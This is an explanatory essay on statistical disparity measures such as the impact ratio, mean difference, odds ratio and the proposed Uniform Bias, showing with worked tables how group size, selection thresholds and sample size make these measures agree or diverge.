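# Why disparity measures can give the same value for very different datasets

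## What the impact ratio and the mean difference measure

A disparity measure summarises in one number how unequally two groups fare when each person has either a good or a bad outcome, such as being hired or turned away, or having an income above or below some line. Two of the most common are the impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of good outcomes by the other's, and the mean difference, which subtracts one rate from the other. Both reduce four counts, the good and bad outcomes in each group, to a single number, so quite different datasets can give the same value.

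The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace civil rights, has long used the impact ratio to screen hiring practices. It has now sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York City requires employers to publish the ratio in yearly "bias audits" of automated hiring tools. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected and analysed 116 of these audits. Software toolkits that check machine-learning models compute both the impact ratio and the mean difference.

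### The two-by-two table

*A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation* (Scarone, Viola and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that hires 200 of 600 applicants. It hires 40 of the 150 women who apply and 160 of the other 450 applicants.

| | Hired | Not hired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (protected group) | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Men (unprotected group) | 160 | 290 | 450 |
| Everyone | 200 | 400 | 600 |

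The protected group, here women, is the group whose possible disadvantage the analyst wants to measure, and everyone else is in the unprotected group. The favourable outcome is being hired. The protected share, P, is the protected group's fraction of everyone in the table, 150/600 or 1/4, and the unprotected share, U, is the remaining 3/4. A group's favourable rate is the fraction of its members who were hired. The rate for women, f_p, is 40/150 = 4/15, about 26.7 percent, and the rate for men, f_u, is 160/450 = 16/45, about 35.6 percent. The overall favourable rate, f, is 200/600 = 1/3.

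These quantities hang together, because the overall rate is an average of the two group rates in which each group counts in proportion to its size:

f = P·f_p + U·f_u = (1/4)(4/15) + (3/4)(16/45) = 1/3

So the overall rate f always lies between the two group rates, and is closer to the rate of the larger group. In this table, it is much closer to the men's rate than to the women's. If the company had hired both groups at rate f, it would have hired 50 women and 150 men.

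### Three ways to compare two rates

The impact ratio is f_p / f_u. In the example it is (4/15) / (16/45) = 0.75, so the company hired women at three quarters of the rate at which it hired men. A value of 1 means equal rates. Some authors call it the "disparate impact ratio".

The mean difference, or statistical parity difference, is f_u − f_p, and a value of 0 means the rates are equal. Here it is 16/45 − 12/45 = 4/45, or about nine percentage points.

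The odds ratio compares the two groups' odds, meaning each group's favourable outcomes divided by its unfavourable ones. The men's odds are 160/290, about 0.55, and the women's are 40/110, about 0.36. Dividing the unprotected group's odds by the protected group's gives roughly 1.52, where 1 would again mean equality. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) attributes much of the odds ratio's popularity to its convenient link with logistic regression. If we count rejections instead of hires, the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal and the mean difference changes sign, but the impact ratio takes on an unrelated value. The company rejected 64.4 percent of the men and 73.3 percent of the women, and the smaller rate is 0.88 of the larger, which looks much milder than the 0.75 for hires.

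Real data can be more unequal than the example. In the Adult dataset, a standard set of demographic records on 32,561 people, 10.9 percent of the women and 30.6 percent of the men earn more than $50,000 a year. Scarone and colleagues compute an impact ratio of 0.36, a mean difference of 0.20 and an odds ratio of 3.58.

The direction of the comparison varies between users, which affects how to read a published figure. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, subtracts in the opposite order, so it would give −4/45 for the hiring example. The functions described in *Common fairness metrics*, the documentation for the Fairlearn toolkit, compare the highest rate with the lowest, regardless of which groups have those rates. If the company instead hires 60 women and 140 men, the mean difference is −4/45 and f_p / f_u is 9/7, or about 1.29, both of which indicate an advantage for women. (Scarone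 and colleagues print 110 men for this case, apparently by mistake, since the hires must add up to 200.) Fairlearn's functions return 4/45 and 0.78, which don't show which group has the advantage.

New York's audits compare many groups at once, so they use a different benchmark. They divide each category's selection rate by the rate of the most selected category. For tools that score applicants without selecting them, they use the share of each category scoring above the median instead. The benchmark category can be very small. In a sample table in the *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York, the highest scoring rate is 75 percent, shared by two categories with 16 and 4 applicants, so every other category is compared with a rate based on only 20 people.

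One can also compare a group with the whole population, including the group itself. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) follows the common practice of comparing a group with everybody outside it, and adds that using the entire population instead typically makes a minimal difference, especially for small groups. In the hiring example, switching to the whole population shrinks the women's gap from 4/45 (0.089) to 1/15 (0.067). The claim holds for a small group because everybody else is then nearly the whole population, but it does not hold for a group that makes up most of the population.

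The ratio and the difference can also disagree with each other. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, give the case of a model that wrongly flags 2 percent of Black defendants and 1 percent of white defendants as future criminals. The difference is 0.01, which looks negligible, and the ratio is 0.5. The link between the two is short enough to write down. When the protected group has the lower rate,

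1 − f_p / f_u = (f_u − f_p) / f_u

so the ratio's distance from 1 is the mean difference divided by the larger of the two rates. (In the hiring example, 4/45 divided by 16/45 is 0.25.) No rate exceeds 1, and therefore the distance from 1 is never smaller than the difference. An impact ratio of 0.8 guarantees a difference of at most 0.2. A difference of 0.1, on the other hand, is compatible with any ratio from 0.9, when the rates are 0.9 and 1, down to 0, when they are 0 and 0.1.

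For these reasons, Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They also asked five groups of authors who had trained models with one of the two methods why they had chosen it. All five had used the difference because earlier papers had used it.

### Two things called a base rate

"Base rate" is a common term in this literature, but its meaning varies. In AIF360 it means the share of favourable labels, either across the whole dataset or within one group. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) uses it for the frequency of positive outcomes in a group. In the hiring table, f is the overall rate, and f_p and f_u are the group rates.

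The other meaning is the fraction of a group that merits the favourable outcome, such as the fraction of applicants who could do the job or of borrowers who would repay. From here on, "overall favourable rate" means f, and "qualification rate" means the fraction that merits the outcome.

If a dataset of past loans records who repaid, the favourable rate in the data is a fair estimate of the qualification rate, at least among people who got loans. Data that record somebody's decisions, such as the hiring table, have no column for merit, so the same table is consistent with very different qualification rates.

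Suppose that the company hired only qualified people, and that 30 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men were qualified, or 45 women and 180 men. The company then hired 40 of the 45 qualified women and 160 of the 180 qualified men, which is eight in nine of each. This meets the standard that Fairlearn calls equal opportunity, under which qualified people in either group have the same chance of selection. Now suppose instead that half of each group was qualified, or 75 women and 225 men. The company then hired 53 percent of the qualified women and 71 percent of the qualified men, which clearly fails the standard. The impact ratio is 0.75 in both cases, and the mean difference and the odds ratio are also unchanged, because the table is the same.

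### Disparity and discrimination

A table is enough to establish a disparity, which is a difference in outcomes, but calling it discrimination is a claim about why the difference arose. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), a report by a panel of US social scientists, defines racial discrimination as either treating people worse because of their race or treating them on the basis of some other, inadequately justified factor in a way that disadvantages a racial group. The definition doesn't mention rates or ratios. The panel lists a series of large gaps, such as 2002 unemployment rates of 10.3 percent among Black workers and 5.1 percent among white workers, but states that it draws no conclusion from these figures about how much discrimination contributed.

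Žliobaitė classifies the impact ratio, the mean difference and the odds ratio as "absolute" measures. They use only group membership and outcome, which amounts to assuming that the people are alike in every other respect. Žliobaitė therefore advises against using them alone on a dataset and treats them as building blocks for "conditional" measures, which first remove the part of a gap that a legitimate factor can explain.

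The hiring example can show how much this may change. Let the 600 people apply for two different jobs. For the harder one to get, 100 women and 100 men apply and the company hires 20 of each. For the easier one, 50 women and 350 men apply, and it hires 20 women and 140 men. The hiring rate is 20 percent for both sexes in the first job and 40 percent for both in the second. The totals are still 40 women and 160 men. One conditional measure in the survey, the unexplained difference, calculates the gap that would follow merely from the two groups applying in different proportions to different jobs, and subtracts it from the mean difference:

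explained part = 0.2 × (100/450 − 100/150) + 0.4 × (350/450 − 50/150) = 4/45

That is the entire gap, so the unexplained difference is 0.

Fairlearn describes a similar case from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men were more likely than women to be admitted overall, but only four of the 85 departments showed a bias against women, and six showed one against men. Women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments.

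A gap that can be explained may still be the result of discrimination. If the company in the example steered women towards the harder job, the distribution of applications would be part of the complaint. The National Research Council makes a similar point about effects that build up across domains. Discrimination by estate agents can segregate housing, which affects schooling, which affects earnings. An employer's data would then show a difference in education that seems to explain the whole gap. Deciding whether to subtract such a difference requires a judgement, beyond the arithmetic, about what counts as a legitimate reason.

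Scarone and colleagues use data from COMPAS, a tool that scores US offenders on how likely they are to commit another crime. In their data, 7.8 percent of women and 12.2 percent of men have a high risk score. They write that the gap their method measures could be discrimination or a real social difference that calls for no correction, and they leave the decision to experts in the field. Courts face a similar question. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact but does not by itself demonstrate illegal discrimination.

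### The same value for different datasets

Disparity measures leave the cause of a disparity in dispute, and they can also disagree about its size. Scarone and colleagues constructed a series of datasets, each with 1,000 people, in which 20 percent of the protected group and 80 percent of the unprotected group always get the favourable outcome. The impact ratio is therefore always 0.25, the mean difference 0.6 and the odds ratio 16. Their own measure, Uniform Bias, compares f_p with the overall rate f instead of with f_u. It puts the protected group's shortfall at about 1.5 percent at one end of the series, well inside the 10 percent that they take as acceptable, and at about 75 percent at the other end. Either the older measures miss a real difference between these datasets, or Uniform Bias depends on something other than how unfairly the protected group fares.

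## Same rates, different group sizes

Scarone and colleagues built the series with rates of 20 and 80 percent and a milder series in the same way. They set a favourable rate for each group and changed only how many of the 1,000 people belong to the protected group. In the milder series, 40 percent of protected people and 50 percent of unprotected people get the favourable outcome. A dataset with 900 protected people therefore has 360 favourable outcomes among them and 50 among the remaining 100.

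| Protected people | With favourable outcome | Unprotected people | With favourable outcome | Overall rate f | Protected favourable outcomes at rate f | Uniform Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 396 | 10 | 5 | 0.401 | 396.99 | 0.25% |
| 900 | 360 | 100 | 50 | 0.410 | 369 | 2.4% |
| 800 | 320 | 200 | 100 | 0.420 | 336 | 4.8% |
| 400 | 160 | 600 | 300 | 0.460 | 184 | 13.0% |
| 100 | 40 | 900 | 450 | 0.490 | 49 | 18.4% |
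| 10 | 4 | 990 | 495 | 0.499 | 4.99 | 19.8% |

The impact ratio is 0.8 and the mean difference is 0.1 in every row. Uniform Bias compares the second column with the sixth. With 900 protected people, for example, the group has 360 favourable outcomes, but at the overall rate it would have 369. The shortfall of 9 is 2.4 percent of 369.

The harsher series has an impact ratio of 0.25 and a mean difference of 0.6 throughout.

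| Protected people | With favourable outcome | Unprotected people | With favourable outcome | Overall rate f | Protected favourable outcomes at rate f | Uniform Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 995 | 199 | 5 | 4 | 0.203 | 201.985 | 1.5% |
| 970 | 194 | 30 | 24 | 0.218 | 211.46 | 8.3% |
| 900 | 180 | 100 | 80 | 0.260 | 234 | 23.1% |
| 500 | 100 | 500 | 400 | 0.500 | 250 | 60.0% |
| 100 | 20 | 900 | 720 | 0.740 | 74 | 73.0% |
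| 5 | 1 | 995 | 796 | 0.797 | 3.985 | 74.9% |

The first series is exactly at the four-fifths rule's threshold, and the second is far below it. By Scarone and colleagues' 10 percent standard for Uniform Bias, each series contains both acceptable and unacceptable datasets. The change between the two occurs when the protected group makes up about 56 percent of the population in the first series and about 96 percent in the second. They conclude that the impact ratio and the mean difference are "not sufficiently descriptive", because both give the same value for rows that they regard as completely different scenarios.

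Uniform Bias falls as the protected group grows, because a group that makes up nearly the whole population has nearly the overall rate, whatever the rate among the few people outside it. When the protected group is very small, the overall rate is close to the unprotected group's rate, so Uniform Bias approaches 1 minus the impact ratio. This limit is 0.2 in the first series and 0.75 in the second.

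### Why the older measures stay constant

If we divide each cell of a two-by-two table by the total number of people, the four fractions add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. We can therefore describe the table's proportions with three independent numbers. P, f_p and f_u are a convenient choice because we can calculate all four fractions from them. For example, protected people with a favourable outcome are a fraction P·f_p of everyone.

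The impact ratio and the mean difference use two of the three. Together they determine both rates:

f_u = mean difference / (1 − impact ratio)

f_p = impact ratio × f_u

For the first series this gives f_u = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and for the second f_u = 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. Neither formula contains P, so the two measures together determine both rates exactly but give no information about group sizes. Adding the odds ratio doesn't help, because it also depends only on f_p and f_u. It is 1.5 in every row of the first series and 16 in every row of the second, and any other measure that depends only on these two rates will be constant too.

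The formulas work except when the two rates are equal. The impact ratio is then 1 and the mean difference is 0, so the division is undefined and the shared rate could be anything. But the overall rate equals that shared rate at every group size, so Uniform Bias is always 0. Group size therefore makes the measures disagree only when there is already a disparity.

With both rates fixed, the overall rate moves in a straight line between them as the protected share grows:

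f = f_u − P·(f_u − f_p)

In the first series, f = 0.5 − 0.1·P. Scarone and colleagues attribute the variation in Uniform Bias to f, which doesn't affect the older measures. This is correct within their tables, but f and P change together there, so the tables can't show which of the two matters.

Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) vary them separately in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, a study of fairness measures for classifiers, using five levels for the protected group's share and five for the share of people in the positive class. (They abbreviate the latter, the "imbalance ratio", as IR, which Scarone and colleagues use for the impact ratio.) Suppose we keep the impact ratio at 0.8 and the overall rate at 0.45, and change only the protected group's share. If half the people are protected, the rates are 0.4 and 0.5 and Uniform Bias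 is 11.1 percent. If 90 percent are protected, the rates must be about 0.44 and 0.55, and Uniform Bias is 2.4 percent. That is the same value as in the first table's row for 900 protected people, where f was 0.41. The value also stays the same if we cut both rates in that row to a tenth, to 0.04 and 0.05, which lowers f to 0.041.

Once we know the impact ratio, then, the protected share alone determines Uniform Bias. An earlier version of the paper, by Scarone, Viola and colleagues (2024), *A Principled Approach for a New Bias Measure*, contains the formula that shows this. With b for Uniform Bias,

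impact ratio = (1 − b) / (1 + b·P/U)

and f does not appear. What separates the rows of the two tables is the relative size of the groups, and an analyst who published the impact ratio next to P would give readers the same information.

### Counting the people affected

Percentages of different totals are hard to compare, so counting people as well is useful. The standard count among US employment analysts is the shortfall, which DCI Consulting's *Minuscule Shortfalls* defines as the number of selections a group would have had at the overall rate minus the number it actually had. In 2020, the US Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) listed the size of the shortfall among its measures of practical significance, along with the impact ratio and the odds ratio.

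At the overall rate the protected group would have n·P·f favourable outcomes, and it actually has n·P·f_p. The gap between f and f_p is U·(f_u − f_p), because the overall rate is pulled away from the protected group's rate only by the people outside the group. Hence

shortfall = n·P·U·(f_u − f_p)

Swapping P and U leaves the shortfall unchanged. In the first series, it is 9 people both when 100 are protected (49 − 40) and when 900 are protected (369 − 360), although Uniform Bias is 18.4 percent in the first case and 2.4 percent in the second. In the two end rows, the shortfall is 0.99, or about one person, but Uniform Bias is about 80 times as large with 10 protected people as with 990.

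The 9 people are a larger share of the smaller group, which explains the percentages. Suppose 9 favourable outcomes are transferred from the unprotected group to the protected group, with the total unchanged. With 900 protected people and 100 unprotected, both rates become 41 percent, so the protected rate rises one percentage point from 40 percent and the unprotected rate falls nine points from 50 percent. With 100 protected people and 900 unprotected, both rates become 49 percent, so the protected rate rises nine points and the unprotected rate falls one.

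The count changes if nobody has to lose a favourable outcome. Raising the protected group to the other group's rate, without changing the other group's outcomes, takes n·P·(f_u − f_p) additional favourable outcomes, which is 10 when 100 people are protected and 90 when 900 are. The earlier count suits a company with a fixed number of vacancies, but this one seems more natural for a test that anyone may pass or a benefit that anyone eligible may receive. By this count, there are nine times as many people to compensate in the row with the low Uniform Bias.

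Both counts resemble measures used in machine learning research. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) wanted to check a classifier on very many subgroups, such as every combination of race and gender, because a classifier can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, while rejecting all Black women. Their definition multiplies a subgroup's share of the population by the distance between its favourable rate and the overall rate. The product, P·(f − f_p), is the shortfall divided by n. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) describe the same rule but measure the distance to the rate for everyone outside the subgroup, so their product is P·(f_u − f_p), the second count divided by n.

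Applied to the first series, they give:

| Protected share | Uniform Bias | Share × gap to overall rate | Share × gap to other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 0.009 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 0.009 | 0.010 |

All three columns depend on group size, and the worst row is different in each. The choice of reference group changes the result by a factor of ten in the top row, but it hardly matters when the group is small, as in the bottom row.

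So anyone who objects that the impact ratio and the mean difference leave out group size also has to say whether a larger group should raise or lower the measure, and the tables don't show which is right. Ferrara and colleagues quote Gohar and Cheng's objection that multiplying by the group's share gives too little weight to unfairness towards small groups. In the last row of the harsher series, for example, one of the five protected people gets the favourable outcome, against 80 percent of everyone else, but the product used by Kearns and colleagues is only 0.003. Uniform Bias for that row is 74.9 percent.

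### Group size and statistical significance

Group size also affects how easily a gap could arise by chance. The usual check is a z statistic, the observed gap divided by the typical size of the gaps that would appear if outcomes had nothing to do with group membership. OFCCP's threshold for statistical significance was a z above 2, or a probability below 0.05. Written in terms of the shortfall,

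z = shortfall / √(n·P·U·f·(1 − f))

The denominator is the typical chance variation in the shortfall, measured in people. With 500 protected people and rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the shortfall is 25 and the typical variation is about 7.9, so z is about 3.2. With 990 protected people and the same rates, the shortfall is 0.99 and the typical variation is about 1.5, so z is about 0.6. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases.

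| Protected people | Uniform Bias | z |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | 0.25% | 0.6 |
| 900 | 2.4% | 1.9 |
| 500 | 11.1% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 18.4% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 19.8% | 0.6 |

In this series, z exceeds 2 only when the protected share is between about 11 and 89 percent. Significance depends on the size of the smaller group, so z is nearly the same at both ends of the table, while Uniform Bias is lowest at one end and highest at the other. The 19.8 percent is not strong evidence of a problem, because it is based on 4 favourable outcomes among 10 people, and 5 would have given the group the same rate as everyone else.

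Unlike the impact ratio, the mean difference and Uniform Bias, z also depends on the total number of people. Scaling the first row up to 9,900 protected and 100 unprotected people keeps all the proportions the same but raises z from 0.6 to 2.0. A very large gap can reach significance even in a small group. In both end rows of the harsher series, z is about 3.3, although the formula relies on a normal approximation that is unreliable for a group of five.

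A confidence interval around the impact ratio makes the same uncertainty visible on the ratio's own scale. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, warn that estimates of the ratio may be unstable when one group is much smaller than the other, and derive its large-sample distribution. Their result simplifies to

standard error = impact ratio × √[(1 − f_p)/(n·P·f_p) + (1 − f_u)/(n·U·f_u)]

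Each denominator is the number of favourable outcomes in one group, so a group with very few of them accounts for most of the sum. With 500 protected people in the first series, the 95 percent interval around 0.8 runs from about 0.69 to 0.91. With 990 protected people, it runs from about 0.30 to 1.30, which covers both severe disadvantage and a clear advantage. Besse and colleagues use a version of the Adult income data with about 48,000 people, and the interval there is only 0.349 to 0.384.

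Ferrara and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a test. They point out that a fixed threshold treats a subgroup of 10 the same as one of 10,000. Their procedure uses a large-sample test if each of the four cells holds at least 30 people. Otherwise, it starts with a flat prior over the four cell probabilities, which favours no split between the cells, and updates it with the observed counts. It then draws many plausible tables and checks whether a difference of zero lies inside the central 95 percent of the results.

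They also work out how small a group can be before the test can no longer find a disadvantage. If half the population gets the unfavourable outcome, a group of 10 needs at least 9 unfavourable outcomes before the test finds a disadvantage. The 10 protected people at the bottom of the first series have 6, which is too few. If 90 percent of the population gets the unfavourable outcome, the smallest group in which the test can find a disadvantage has 35 members, all of whom must have the unfavourable outcome.

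This does not make z a better measure of disparity than the impact ratio, because a significant result is only evidence that some gap exists beyond chance, and in a large enough dataset a trivial gap will be significant. But the end rows of the constructed tables combine an extreme group share with a total of only 1,000 people, so much of the contrast between them depends on the outcomes of five or ten people.

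### Two real datasets

The constructed series match exactly by design. Real datasets seldom do, but two called Fertility and Bank come close. They are among the nine public datasets whose counts appear in the earlier version of the paper by Scarone and colleagues.

| | Fertility | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 45,211 |
| Protected share P | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Protected rate f_p | 10/87 = 0.115 | 2,755/27,214 = 0.101 |
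| Unprotected rate f_u | 2/13 = 0.154 | 2,534/17,997 = 0.141 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Mean difference | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Odds ratio | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Uniform Bias | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Shortfall | 0.4 people | 429 people |
| z | 0.4 | 12.8 |

The three older measures are nearly the same for Bank and Fertility, but Uniform Bias is about three times as large for Bank, which puts Bank above the 10 percent line and Fertility below it. Scarone and colleagues print 0 for Fertility instead of 0.04. At the overall rate of 12 percent, the 87 protected people would have 10.44 favourable outcomes. They round this to 10, the number the group actually has, so the calculated shortfall is zero.

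Most of the difference in Uniform Bias between Fertility and Bank comes from group size. If we keep Fertility's two rates but use Bank's protected share, Uniform Bias rises from 0.04 to 0.12. The remaining difference of about 0.01 comes from Bank's slightly lower impact ratio.

The group and outcome labels serve to try out the formulas, so neither figure is a finding about injustice. In Fertility, the protected group is people who had no childhood diseases, and the "favourable" outcome is a diagnosis coded "O", meaning altered rather than normal. In Bank, the protected group is married people.

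Fertility is also far too small to support a comparison to two decimal places. Only two of its 13 unprotected people have the diagnosis being counted. If one of those two had received the other diagnosis, the impact ratio would be 1.49 instead of 0.75, and Uniform Bias would be about −0.04, a small advantage for the protected group. A similar change to one record in Bank would leave the impact ratio at 0.72 and Uniform Bias at 0.13.

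## Same score gap, different selection thresholds

The impact ratio and the mean difference stay the same when group sizes change, but both change when the employer moves the selection threshold, even if it still ranks people the same way.

Personnel psychologists study this with a simple model. Each person has a score, such as a test result, and those above a cut-off get the favourable outcome. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread, but the protected group's average is lower. The standardised score gap, d, is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

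Take d = 0.5, and suppose that the cut-off lies 1.28 standard deviations below the unprotected group's average. A normal distribution has 90 percent of its area above that point, so 90 percent of the unprotected group pass. The protected group's average is half a standard deviation closer to the cut-off, at a distance of 0.78, and only 78 percent of that group pass. In general,

f_p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(f_u) − d)

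where Φ(x) is the fraction of a normal distribution below the point x standard deviations above its average, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse calculation, from a fraction to a distance.

| Unprotected group passing | Protected group passing | Impact ratio | Mean difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.3% | 0.87 | 0.12 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 30.9% | 0.62 | 0.19 | 2.24 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 | 0.06 | 2.86 |

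The score gap is the same in every row, but the impact ratio falls by more than half from top to bottom. The mean difference rises and then falls. It is largest when the cut-off is halfway between the two averages, where about 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other pass, and it approaches zero as the employer selects nearly everybody or nearly nobody. Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, found the same shrinkage in a classifier trained on the Adult data when only its threshold changed.

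With this gap, the impact ratio reaches 0.8 when about 81 percent of the unprotected group and 65 percent of the protected group pass. An employer can therefore satisfy a ratio test by selecting more people, without changing how it ranks them. This is easy for a body that sets a pass mark, but a company with a hundred applicants for ten vacancies can't select more than ten.

Uniform Bias also varies, because it is a function of the impact ratio and the protected share. If the groups are the same size, it is 7 percent in the top row, 24 percent in the middle row and 46 percent in the bottom row. Only the top row meets Scarone and colleagues' 10 percent standard.

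### Different gaps behind the same ratio

The formula also works in reverse. An analyst who knows both rates can calculate the score gap that would produce them:

d = Φ⁻¹(f_u) − Φ⁻¹(f_p)

All the following pairs of rates have an impact ratio of 0.8.

| Unprotected group passing | Protected group passing | Mean difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
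| 90% | 72% | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 79.2% | 0.20 | 1.51 |

So a test that requires a ratio of 0.8 allows a gap more than five times as large when 90 percent of the unprotected group pass as when 10 percent do. In *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, Raghavan and Kim (2026) illustrate the four-fifths rule, which they point out is not a legal rule, with selection rates of 67 and 90 percent. Those rates have a ratio of 0.74 and imply a gap of 0.84. If the higher rate were 10 percent, the same ratio would imply a gap of only 0.16.

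A fixed mean difference can also correspond to different score gaps. A difference of ten percentage points implies a score gap of 0.25 if the selection rates are 55 and 45 percent, 0.61 if they are 95 and 85 percent, and 1.10 if they are 11 and 1 percent.

However, the score gap does not reflect group size, because it depends only on the two rates. It is 0.25 throughout Scarone and colleagues' milder series and 1.68 throughout the harsher one.

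### Forecasting the impact ratio

Employers can use the model to estimate a test's impact before adopting the test. *Within-group norming and other forms of score adjustment in preemployment testing* (Sackett and Wilk, 1994) calculates that a gap of 0.25 standard deviations is enough to break the four-fifths rule when an employer selects half of the majority group, and that a smaller gap is enough when the employer selects 10 percent. The paper gives muscular endurance, on which men score about 1.5 standard deviations higher than women, as an example of a stable gap. According to the table above, an endurance test would satisfy the rule only if about 99 percent of the men passed.

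*Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009) tabulates the impact ratio for score gaps (d) from 0 to 1.5 at nine selection rates. With d = 0.5, the ratio rises from 0.20 when the employer selects 1 percent of the majority to 0.98 when it selects 99 percent. (They calculated the 0.20 from rounded rates, and the exact figure is about 0.24.) For gaps above 0.5, the ratio usually stays below 0.8 until the majority's selection rate reaches about 90 percent. They write in one sentence that the ratio rises as d grows, but their table correctly shows it falling.

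The number of vacancies often fixes the selection rate, so an employer may try to reduce d instead by adding another test with a smaller gap. Sackett and Ellingson worked out in 1997 how far this helps. For two equally weighted tests with gaps d₁ and d₂ and correlation r,

combined d = (d₁ + d₂) / √(2 + 2r)

If an employer combines a test that has a gap of 1 with an uncorrelated test that has no gap, the formula gives a combined gap of 0.71, because the total score keeps the whole original gap while its spread grows only by a factor of √2. Sackett and colleagues write that many of their colleagues would guess 0.5. At a 50 percent selection rate, the impact ratio would rise from 0.32 to 0.48. Three more uncorrelated tests without a gap would lower the combined gap to 0.45 and raise the ratio to about 0.65, still well short of 0.8. Adding a test can also widen the gap, since two uncorrelated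 tests with gaps of 1.0 and 0.8 have a combined gap of 1.27.

These are expected values, and results in small applicant pools may differ from them a lot. Sackett and colleagues reproduce calculations for an employer that hires 30 of 300 applicants, 60 of whom belong to the minority group. With no score gap, the impact ratio falls below 0.8 in 24 percent of samples. With a gap of 0.5, the ratio is 0.8 or higher in about 12 percent of samples.

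Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers that screen applicants in two stages. With no underlying gap and 200 applicants, 12 percent of them from minorities, the four-fifths rule gave a false alarm 10 to 35 percent of the time. With realistic gaps, a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview violated the rule in about 75 percent of cases. Following up each alarm with a significance test markedly reduced false alarms.

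### Ratios of success and ratios of failure

The impact ratio compares success rates, but one can also compare failure rates by dividing 1 − f_p by 1 − f_u. With d = 0.5, this failure ratio is 1.07 when 10 percent of the unprotected group pass, 1.38 when 50 percent pass and 2.17 when 90 percent pass. As more people pass, the impact ratio approaches 1 while the failure ratio moves away from 1, so the disparity appears to shrink by the first measure and grow by the second.

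Both changes have the same cause. Suppose the groups are equally large. Among people who score exactly at the cut-off, there are 46 protected people for every 100 unprotected people at the 10 percent cut-off, 88 at the 50 percent cut-off, and 167 at the 90 percent cut-off. The protected group's share grows as the score falls. When an employer lowers its cut-off slightly, the protected group makes up a larger share of the people it adds than of those it had already selected, so the impact ratio rises. The protected group's share is larger still among the people who remain below the cut-off, so the failure ratio rises too.

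Employment cases usually compare selection rates, with 0.8 as the rule of thumb, while housing cases usually compare rejection rates, with 1.25. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) warns that the two ratios are not inverses of each other, even though 1.25 is the inverse of 0.8. The two rules are equivalent only when the unprotected group's selection rate is 5/9, about 56 percent. The rejection rule is stricter above that rate, and the selection rule is stricter below it. In the example, a decision-maker that accepts 90 percent of the unprotected group passes the selection rule with a ratio of 0.87 but fails the rejection rule with 2.17. One that accepts 10 percent fails the selection rule with 0.37 but passes the rejection rule with 1.07.

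### Scanlan's argument

James Scanlan, a lawyer in Washington, has been describing this pattern since 1987, most fully in *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014). The paper argues that as an outcome becomes rarer, the relative difference between groups in experiencing it tends to grow, while the relative difference in avoiding it tends to shrink. Scanlan thinks researchers who overlook this pattern mistake a change in how common an outcome is for a change in inequality.

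US income data for 2004 provide an example that doesn't involve test scores. In that year, 31.0 percent of Black people and 14.9 percent of white people had incomes below 125 percent of the poverty line, a ratio of 2.08. Below 75 percent of the line, the figures were 17.8 and 7.2 percent, a ratio of 2.48. Lifting everyone with an income between 75 and 100 percent of the line out of poverty would thus increase the ratio of Black to white poverty rates, while bringing the two groups' rates of avoiding poverty closer together.

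Scanlan finds a perverse incentive in US mortgage lending. Federal regulators, concerned about large racial differences in rejection rates, encouraged lenders to relax their criteria. Doing so tends to reduce the relative difference in approval rates but increase the relative difference in rejection rates. The regulators kept judging lenders by rejection rates, so lenders that followed their advice became more likely to face a discrimination suit. Scanlan makes the same argument about school suspensions. In preschools, which rarely suspend a child more than once, the rate of multiple suspensions was about 4.4 times as high for Black children as for white children. In later grades, where multiple suspensions are more common, it was 3.0 times as high. The score gap that would produce these rates is nearly the same in both cases (0.49 and 0.51).

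The National Center for Health Statistics addressed part of the argument in 2005. Between 1990 and 1998, the share of women over 40 who had mammograms rose from 52.7 to 68.0 percent among non-Hispanic white women and from 45.2 to 60.2 percent among Hispanic women. The ratio of the white rate to the Hispanic rate fell from 1.17 to 1.13, but for going without a mammogram, the ratio of the Hispanic rate to the white rate rose from 1.16 to 1.24. The agency recommended that researchers always compare rates of the adverse outcome, for consistency. Scanlan objects that the same forces cause both differences, so researchers can't tell whether those forces have become stronger by always reporting the same one.

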